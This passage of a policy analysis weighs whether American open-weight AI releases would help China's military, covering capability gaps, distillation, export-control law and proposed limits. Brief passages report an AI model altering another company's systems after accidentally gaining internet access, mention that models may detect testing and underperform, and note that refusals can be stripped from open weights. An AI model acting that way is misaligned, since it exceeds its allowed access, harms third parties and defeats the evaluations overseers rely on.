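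American open-weight models used to trail Chinese ones clearly. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, scored Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra at 48 and China's Kimi K2.6 at 54. The first twelve entries in its November ranking of large open-weight models, *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*, were all Chinese. Amazon's Ergo has since closed much of the gap. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that Ergo came fourth among open models and 32nd overall on agent tasks, in a ranking that Amazon did not run.

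| Measurement | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with the US frontier | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open weights with closed models | 4 months behind on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with the US frontier | 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months behind |
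| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months behind |
| Amazon, December 2026 | Ergo with Kimi K3.1 Pro | Ergo ahead on 4 tests, Kimi on 8 |

The House Homeland Security Committee concluded in November that people could no longer assume a safe six-month American lead in cybersecurity. But its main example, the Zhipu model that rivals Mythos Preview, still implies a lag of about five months.

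Until M4, the best Chinese model was usually one that anyone could download. In Epoch AI's data, the downloadable Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Alibaba's hosted models from the same spring. If Chinese labs closed their best models, the best Chinese model would be better than any Chinese model available for download for the first time in this period. How much a user gained from US weights would then depend on whether they could still get the closed model or only the downloadable ones.

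### Five users under four kinds of closure

The table below gives the estimated gain for five kinds of user, assuming that all the leading Chinese labs close their best models in the same way, that US open weights have since surpassed the last Chinese open weights, and that ordinary Chinese customers can still use the labs' hosted services.

| User | Weights delayed | Weights barred to foreigners | Weights installed for state customers | Hosted access only |
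|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLA units | Small, unless the delay is long | None | None with a contract | Large on isolated networks |
| Arms-company institutes | Small, unless the delay is long | None | None with a contract, otherwise large | Large for secret work |
| Universities | Small | None | Moderate, for work that alters weights | Moderate, for work that alters weights |
| Small firms | None | None | Small, mainly for private data | Small, mainly for private data |
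| Leading labs | None or small | None | Small | Small |

The PLA's use of US releases would depend almost entirely on whether Chinese labs agreed to install their closed models on its networks. A unit with a contract for this would have a better model than any US open one, as long as Chinese closed models stayed ahead. Otherwise, the unit would be in the same position as the ChatBIT team in 2023, with a US model as the strongest it could run privately.

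Arms-company institutes vary more than the table shows. A large state aircraft maker could negotiate its own installation of a closed model, but a small institute with an exploratory project might not be worth a lab's time. The small institute would also find it easier to download an open-weight model than to ask for a budget.

Universities can do a lot of research through a hosted service, but they can't freely fine-tune the model or examine its internals. They would benefit mainly from smaller US releases, and only if Chinese labs closed their small models too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less, so universities using them are not very far behind.

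Small firms mostly want a cheap service that works, and a closed Chinese model can provide that. They would also have trouble renting Ergo from a large Chinese cloud company. The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) explains that a company with more than $20 million in gross revenue in any twelve months, including affiliates' revenue, needs a separate agreement with Amazon to offer Ergo as a service. A Chinese cloud company might ignore the rule at home, but one with foreign business would be taking a legal risk.

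### When US weights would overtake the last Chinese ones

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose the best Chinese open weights are six months behind the closed frontier when Chinese labs stop publishing. The last published model stays the same while the frontier advances, so after t months it is 6 + t months behind. Suppose also that US open weights stay ten months behind. Measured in months of progress, the gain for someone who can use only downloaded models is

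G(t) = max(0, (6 + t) − 10) = max(0, t − 4)

| Months after closure | Last Chinese weights | US open weights | Gain from US weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months behind | 10 months behind | None |
| 4 | 10 months behind | 10 months behind | None |
| 8 | 14 months behind | 10 months behind | 4 months |
| 12 | 18 months behind | 10 months behind | 8 months |

American weights become the best models available to download after four months, and their lead then grows by a month every month. But a user who can still reach the newest closed Chinese models gains nothing from the American weights at any point, if those Chinese models stay six months behind.

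The same calculation applies to delayed releases. If Chinese labs publish every model three months late, their weights are nine months behind and still better than the American ones. With a six-month delay, their weights are twelve months behind, and the American weights are two months ahead of them and so a better choice for users on isolated networks.

In December 2026 the wait could be much shorter than four months, because Ergo and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already close. American companies have also released strong models fairly often. Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Amazon each took the lead among US open-weight developers between May and December. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) put Inkling three points ahead of Nvidia's model in July.

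Further training could still improve the last open Chinese weights somewhat. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Zhipu as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. Zhipu released the two models two months apart. A PLA contractor probably couldn't match Zhipu's engineers, but a well-funded one could keep an old Chinese model useful for longer than the example suggests.

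The example also assumes that American companies would keep releasing open models at the same pace without Chinese weights. Most of the large US open models released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. American companies would still release original models such as Inkling, but there would be fewer American releases overall.

### What a leading lab could still take

A lab that trains its own models could use US weights as a base for further training, as a design to study, or as a teacher for distillation.

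A Chinese lab that built on an American model would save the computing used to train it, but this would help only if the lab couldn't do as much training itself. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, so Moonshot would have gained nothing by starting from gpt-oss. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about eleven times as much as for Kimi K2.5. If an American company published a base model trained on that scale, a Chinese lab with too few chips would benefit from more computing than it had used on its own model. The lab would have to adopt the American design, though, because it couldn't add the weights to a model built differently.

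The files also show the model's exact design, including the number of layers and how the model divides work among its parts. Engineers can run the model and record what happens inside it. But the lab would still have to choose its own data and training settings, as 01.AI did for Yi.

Distillation from open weights has technical advantages over distillation from a closed service. A closed service usually returns only text, and many American developers hide their models' reasoning to make copying harder. With the weights, a lab can see all the reasoning and the probability the model gave to every possible next word. If a model completes "the valve should be" with "closed", the probabilities might be 70% for "closed", 25% for "shut" and 5% for "open", which teaches the student model that "shut" is nearly as good. The lab can also collect as many answers as its hardware allows, without anyone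 banning its accounts.

All this is less valuable when the teacher model is weak. On Amazon's test of very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5, Kimi 13.1 and Claude Fable 5.2 72.6. Moonshot could learn something from Ergo about such tasks, but it could learn far more from Fable, even through an account that Anthropic might close at any moment.

### Other routes for American capability

Open weights compete with several other routes. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, describes three ways China tries to overcome chip export controls: getting more computing power, industrial espionage, and unauthorised distillation of closed American models.

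| Channel | What it provides | Main limit | Who benefits most |
|---|---|---|---|
| US open weights | A complete model that runs offline | American companies keep their best models closed | Isolated users and small research groups |
| Distillation from closed models | Answers from stronger models | Account bans and hidden reasoning | Leading labs |
| Chips | Capacity to train and run any model | Export controls and cost | Leading labs and large state users |
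| Cloud access | The same capacity, rented | The provider can end it, and secret data can't go there | Leading labs |
| Theft of closed weights | Possibly a frontier model | The developers' security | Whoever the thief chooses to supply |
| Published research | Methods and designs | The user still has to pay for training | Leading labs and universities |

Distillation from closed models is probably more useful to the leading labs than US open weights are. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported from three labs came to between 150 billion and 400 billion tokens. CNAS claims that even a third of this would exceed DeepSeek's fine-tuning dataset for R1, estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, "by orders of magnitude", but a third would be about 8 to 21 times the size of that dataset. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges. If these were of average length, they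 would come to 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset.

Nobody knows how much distillation improved the labs' models. CNAS explains that a proper experiment would mean training the same large model twice, with and without the copied answers, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. It argues instead that competitive firms were unlikely to go to so much trouble for no benefit, which is reasonable evidence that distillation helped but doesn't show how much. Distilling a hosted model also saves the lab's own chips for training, because the model runs on American hardware, whereas a lab that distils Ergo has to run Ergo itself.

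The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was so weak at writing exploits. This is plausible, since American developers of closed models block many hacking requests, and a lab can't train on answers it doesn't receive. An American open-weight model with strong hacking skills could supply those answers, because anyone with the weights can remove the refusals.

Chips have a more lasting effect than any single model because a lab can use a chip for every model it trains over several years, while a downloaded model starts to fall behind as soon as the next one appears. China is also trying to reduce its dependence on American hardware. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described an effort that covers chips, data centres, models and applications.

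Stolen frontier weights could make every open release irrelevant to whoever received them. Someone who had Fable 5.2 would gain little from Ergo, which scored higher on only one of the twelve tests in Amazon's comparison, a test of professional work on which nearly all the models scored between 80 and 91. But theft is uncertain, and a government that stole a frontier model would probably not risk exposure by giving it to every university that asked.

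### The arguments for and against a main channel

The best argument that US releases would become a main channel is that a chip shortage could leave even closed Chinese models behind American open weights. In this scenario, Chinese labs close their best models to earn money from hosted access, but they can't train new ones fast enough to keep up. In late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) raised the possibility of a nine-month lag and named export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. If closed Chinese models did fall nine months behind while American open weights stayed seven months behind, the American weights would be two months ahead of any Chinese model, open or closed. Isolated PLA units would gain the most, but universities, firms and even the leading labs would also have a reason to download the American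 weights.

American companies might well supply such models. Amazon is selling Ergo as an alternative to Chinese models, and the House committees want the United States to build more. If Chinese weights disappeared from the world market, users outside China would need a replacement, and the company that provided it could sell them hosting and support.

One argument against US releases becoming a main channel is that many Chinese companies release strong models. The twelve Chinese entries at the top of Artificial Analysis's November ranking came from nine companies, and all scored between 318 and 341. If Moonshot and DeepSeek closed their best models, users could switch to one from Tencent, Xiaomi or Zhipu with little loss. American weights would become the obvious choice only if all nine companies stopped publishing, and a smaller company gains attention by publishing when its larger rivals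 don't. The Chinese government could order them all to stop, but if it cared enough to do that, it would presumably make sure its own army still got the models.

Whether US releases would become a main channel also depends on why Chinese labs close their models. If they do so because they have caught up with the closed frontier, as under DeepSeek's strictest tier, their models will be better than anything American companies publish openly. The restrictions would hurt isolated users without an installation, but the labs and their state customers would not need American weights.

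American companies might also publish fewer open-weight models if Chinese labs closed their best ones, since competition from free Chinese models is one reason to give away weights. It is hard to tell whether weaker competition would outweigh the attraction of a larger market.

Whether US releases would become a main channel depends mostly on three things: whether all the capable Chinese labs stop publishing, whether the state gets private copies of the models they withhold, and whether US open-weight models overtake the best closed Chinese ones. If the labs all stop publishing and the state gets no private copies, US releases become very important to the PLA. If US open-weight models overtake the best closed Chinese ones, they become important to almost everyone in China, regardless of which models the labs withhold. On the evidence from 2026, this looks possible but unlikely, because Kimi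 K3.1 Pro still beats Ergo on most public tests and M4 is reportedly stronger than Kimi. Of the three, Beijing can most easily control the state's access, since it can order a lab to install a model on a military network.

US weights would therefore most likely play a limited role after a closure. PLA units with contracts would keep running Chinese models, while university groups and small institutes without contracts would download American ones. These groups and institutes also do military research, and a team like ChatBIT's might again find that an American model was the best it could get.

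## What US limits on open release could and could not change

If Chinese developers stopped releasing open weights, US export law wouldn't keep small Chinese institutes and university groups from switching to American ones, because it mostly doesn't cover software and technology that anyone can download. The US government could change the rules for future releases, but it can't recall models that American companies have already published. So far it has restricted only closed models, and in November 2026 two House committee chairmen asked it to help American companies publish more open ones.

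### Why a public release escapes export controls

Under the Export Control Reform Act, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Cremean (2026) treats the Act as central to the dispute over AI exports, because adversaries can use American AI to strengthen their armed forces, but overzealous controls also do harm.

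BIS's rules mostly exclude published material. Under *§ 734.7 Published* (eCFR), they stop applying to unclassified software or technology once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which can be done by posting it on a website open to everyone.

Once a model's weights are published, it makes no difference for export licensing who downloads them. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that generally need a licence to receive American goods and technology. Zhipu is on the list, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, and so is the Beijing Institute of Technology, where ChatBIT's first author works. An American company would normally need a licence to send either of them an unpublished model, but both can download the same files without one if the company posts them on Hugging Face.

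The first Llama may not have qualified for the exemption, since Meta approved applicants one by one and did not let them pass the weights on. Later Llama licences restrict how people use the models but let them share copies, so the exemption appears to cover those models. Because it covers only the files, an American engineer who helped a Chinese military intelligence unit fine-tune Llama could still violate separate rules on what US citizens may do for such units.

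The same regulation still controls some published items, including certain encryption software and files that a machine tool or 3D printer can use to make a gun. BIS could presumably add weights to these exceptions, but a developer might challenge the change as a restriction on speech. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people don't read weights that way. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system regardless.

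A new exception would have to take effect before a model's release. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, so controls work only at the right chokepoints. For an American open-weight model, the obvious chokepoint is the company's decision to post the files.

### US policy from 2024 to 2026

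In July 2024 the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised against restricting open weights for now. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. It also wanted the government to assess the risk an open model adds beyond that of closed models and other existing technology, which is close to the counterfactual gain.

In January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS (2025) issued a rule on the export of AI chips and models. It created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to *The Parting Blow*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, exporters would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country. BIS would presume approval for a group of allied countries and refusal for all others. The rule exempted freely available weights, according to the law firm Akin Gump's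 *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*.

The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that BIS could adjust. Training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about a twentieth of that, by Epoch AI's estimate. Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, or roughly a third of the threshold. Even without the exemption for open weights, neither model would have needed a licence.

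BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before the deadline. In July the administration's AI Action Plan endorsed open models on the grounds that they could become global standards in business and research. It left developers to decide whether to release their models openly.

In June 2026 the administration applied export controls to closed models. Its order required a licence to give any foreign person access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even inside the United States, and Anthropic switched both models off worldwide until 1 July. It is unclear whether hosted access counts as an export, because users receive the model's answers but not its weights. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026)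 quotes OpenAI as saying that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Axios' *AI+ Government* called this a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies without clear rules. The administration finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in early August but didn't publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that American open-weight models were exempt. The review therefore left out the models that nobody could withdraw, even though it covered models whose developers could still cut off a dangerous user.

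*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association. The campaign opposed a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for distillation. Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations also signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models.

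MacCarthy uses Meta to show what the exemption leaves out. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's mistake gave Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 access to the internet, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta later based its open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, on the version after 1.1.

By early December the US government had announced no limit on American open releases. Most of the activity since August has concerned Chinese models. A September bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation. In November the government was considering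 making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

### What each kind of limit would do

A company or the government could choose among several release rules for a new American model.

| Rule | What Chinese users would get | Main leak |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | The full model at once | None, because access is already open |
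| Delayed release | The same model, months later | Theft, or distillation of the hosted version during the wait |
| Selected capabilities withheld | A general model without, for example, advanced hacking skills | Further training that restores the skill |
| Vetted users only | Nothing officially | Any approved user who passes on the files |
| Ban above a capability level | Only American models below the level | Theft, and models published in other countries |

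A delay would affect isolated users only if Chinese labs stopped publishing their weights and did not install their closed models for the army. In the invented example in the previous section, American open weights stay ten months behind the closed frontier and overtake the last Chinese ones four months after Chinese labs stop publishing. If the US government imposed a further six-month wait, American weights would be sixteen months behind and would overtake the Chinese ones after ten months instead of four. From then on, a PLA unit that could use only downloaded models would be six months further behind than without the rule.

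Delaying open release is more useful against hacking. While a model is available only as a hosted service, software companies can use it to find and fix flaws before attackers can run it privately. The fixes help only once they are installed, and hospitals and small firms are often slow to install them.

Withholding a capability works best when it is fairly separate from the model's other skills. Kimi K3 was good at designing web pages but poor at writing exploits, so a model can be useful for software work and still weak at attacks. But Zhipu's model was building complete exploits by September. A military user with a strong teacher model could also train some of the missing skill back in. Much of what the PLA wants is ordinary office work, including translation and document writing, and no developer would remove those abilities.

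Meta tried vetted access to weights in February 2023, and the files leaked within a week. If each approved user has a chance p of leaking the files, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n users does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each approved user has an independent 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 63% with 100 users and over 99% with 500. A developer could lower each user's risk by marking each copy and suing anyone who leaks one, but a spy inside an approved company would still need to succeed only once. Giving vetted users access through a hosted service is safer because they never hold the weights, though they can still train another model on the answers.

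Vetting also defeats much of the purpose of an open release. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that export controls would force developers to check every customer, which would destroy open access while doing little about foreign risks. It recommends deciding model by model.

A ban on open release above a certain threshold needs a measure on which to base the threshold. The operations used to train a model are easy to count but are a poor guide to what it can do. An American company could use about seventeen times as many operations as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5 and stay under a limit of 10²⁶. Tests of specific skills are more relevant, but developers can train models to do well on them, and a model may detect that it is being tested and perform below its ability.

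The government could instead compare a new model with the best one already available for download anywhere. A ban on releasing anything stronger would block every release that gave isolated Chinese users a gain and allow the rest. It would also block the models that American companies need to publish to overtake their Chinese competitors. In China, the ban could keep the reference point in DeepSeek's release policy lower, so that more of its models would need approval from its ethics committee.

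### Arguments for limits

Meta's experience shows that a licence can't keep a military institute from using a model. A company that wants to deny its model to the PLA must therefore withhold the weights. Some models may not be worth withholding, and ChatBIT's small gains suggest that the first Llama may have been one of them.

Supporters of limits also point out that a company that wrongly holds a model back can publish it later, but it can't recall a model once others have downloaded it. This is a good reason to be cautious about a model with a new and dangerous capability. The argument is weaker for general models because they go out of date quickly. Chinese users still have the copies of Llama 3.1 they downloaded in 2024, but few would now choose it over a recent Qwen model.

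*The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds it inconsistent that Washington spent three years on controls meant to slow China's AI development and then exempted published weights. The essay is right about the inconsistency. A PLA institute may have to smuggle in an H100, but it can download Ergo from a public site. Still, chips are worth far more to a lab than one model that is mostly weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro. A rule covering chips but not weights could be sensible if the weights add very little.

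The exemption would be harder to defend if China kept its best models at home. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, think Beijing is converging on a tiered system much like the one legal experts proposed in May, with the most sensitive models confined to China. Chinese labs could then learn from American open weights, while American developers could not learn from the best Chinese models. Washington might use its own limits on open release to bargain for access to those models.

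But Cheung and Wang also explain that China supports open weights partly to make up for a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders say has left the country about two years behind. If Beijing closed its models because that shortage had eased, Chinese labs could still take American weights without sharing their own, but they would have less use for those weights than they do now and might gain little from them.

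Another argument is that open models discourage investment. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called them "inherently decelerationist" because free models make frontier ones less attractive to fund. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, replies that he misunderstands how markets create value, and recommends keeping a mix of open and closed models. OpenAI has an interest in the question, and American labs have kept spending heavily while free Chinese models improved. A US limit also wouldn't remove those Chinese models from the market.

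### How much a limit could take away

A limit on American releases can deny Chinese users only what they would have gained from those releases. If the government had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo on 1 December, someone in China who could use Kimi K3.1 Pro would have missed out on better performance in only four of the twelve tests in Amazon's comparison. American companies would have lost their strongest domestic open model, and that loss would have outweighed the benefit of denying Ergo to the Chinese military.

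The case for limiting US open release because of China depends on two things that have not happened. All the capable Chinese labs would have to stop publishing their models, and the PLA would have to fail to get private copies. The US government could prepare for that situation by measuring, at each major release, how far American open-weight models exceed the best alternative available to Chinese military users, and by deciding in advance what margin would justify a delay.

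Outsiders may not learn that a Chinese lab has installed a closed model on a military network, and unless they do, they can't tell whether the military unit gains anything from Ergo. By the time they find out, American companies may have published several more models.

### Arguments against limits

Opponents of limits can point out that a ban on publishing weights would leave other routes open. Chinese labs could still distil closed models and rent or buy chips. IANS reports that American firms also sell labelled training data to Chinese labs, and the House chairmen want closer scrutiny of these sales. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide AI openness into components including data, source code and weights, and a limit on weights would not restrict data or source code.

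Chinese labs' ability to distill closed American models is a poor reason to leave open release unrestricted, particularly if companies are working to prevent distillation. Zhou reports that in October Anthropic stopped users from altering a conversation's history, to make its models' reasoning harder to extract. But distillation gives the leading Chinese labs access to stronger models than any American company releases openly, so restricting open weights first would address the smaller problem.

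William Hannas goes further and doubts that anyone could keep China out, but his doubt applies better to methods than to weights. Chinese researchers who know exactly how Amazon trained Ergo would still need the chips and data to train something similar. OpenAI and Anthropic have also kept the weights of their best models from spreading publicly. Hannas's doubt is harder to dismiss if a determined state tries to steal those weights.

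An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would push the rest of the world toward Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups can't train a frontier model, so they will build on whichever open ones exist. Luong writes that wide adoption of Chinese models strengthens China because users make more improvements to them, which attract more users. By October, the three most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post.

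This happened while American companies were free to publish. It is also unclear how much influence a popular open model gives its country. DoorDash could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, and the United States gained little influence over Chinese labs from their years of building on Llama. Influence through hosting, support and technical standards may last longer. A strict limit on open release would still make matters worse for American developers, because customers who want to run a strong model on their own servers would have fewer American ones to choose from.

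Limits on open release would hinder researchers who study how models work internally or test whether safeguards survive fine-tuning, because both kinds of work require the weights. Giving vetted researchers access would serve large universities fairly well, but it would do less for a student in Nairobi or a two-person firm. Approval might also take months, whereas researchers can now download the weights and start. The loss would be small if a limit covered only a few of the strongest models, which most academics can't afford to run.

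### The House committees' American alternative

The November report by the two House committees contains twelve recommendations. The first group, headed "Build the American Alternative", includes a national open-weight initiative, according to Smalley. The chairmen also asked the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to direct agencies to use their products, which they thought would make private companies more confident in them.

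Others want to encourage American open models in other ways. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a "safe harbor", which usually means legal protection for companies that meet set conditions. Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority.

All of these proposals conflict with limits on release. The committees treat the PLA's use of DeepSeek as a warning, but the PLA could download a successful American replacement just as easily. Public money might then fund a model that ends up in a Chinese command system.

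How serious this conflict is depends on how good the American model becomes. If it only matches the Chinese ones, Airbnb and DoorDash get a domestic substitute and the PLA gains nothing new. If it is much better, the PLA may gain as well, particularly if Chinese developers stop publishing their weights. The committees could reduce the conflict by supporting cheap models that developers install for approved American customers without publishing the weights. Airbnb could still adapt such a model and run it on its own servers. Any installation could leak, and researchers and small firms might be left out, but the weights would not be on a public site from the first day.

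Most of the other recommendations concern which models Americans use, and would not change what a laboratory in Beijing can download. The committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and to evaluate those models systematically. They also propose an "AI bill of materials" that would show buyers which models a product contains. Such a record might have revealed the Moonshot model inside Composer 2 sooner.

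### Misuse outside China

A dangerous model could justify limits on open release even if it didn't help China's military. The House Homeland Security Committee describes computer break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. Public reports said the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. MacCarthy describes a researcher who asked a Chinese open-weight model without safeguards how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't say whether the answer was correct.

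A criminal gang or terrorist group may gain much more from an open model than a PLA unit does, because it has no state laboratory and a closed service may ban it. But it can also download Chinese weights. An American limit would protect people from such groups only if the American model was better at the dangerous task than every model already available. Zhipu's release has made that condition hard to meet for hacking. A single new capability could matter a great deal for biological weapons, and the likelihood that another country would publish the same thing within a year would be a poor reason to release it.

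A US ban on a dangerous model would also hinder common criminals more than the PLA. MacCarthy points out that people usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A ban would push the model onto sites that most people avoid. The PLA has its own servers and could use a Chinese platform, so the ban would barely inconvenience it.

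MacCarthy wants all American and foreign models to pass US safety reviews before entering the American market, and he wants China to cooperate on the most dangerous ones. Beijing has its own reasons to cooperate on pathogen risks, since an epidemic could spread to China. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue for technical safeguards, better preparation by society and new standards. These measures would let companies keep publishing most models, but the safeguards would have to work even after people alter the weights.

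A safety limit would have to be based on what a model can do, regardless of who downloads it. If an American company built an open model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the government would have reason to stop the release even if every Chinese military laboratory already had a better model.
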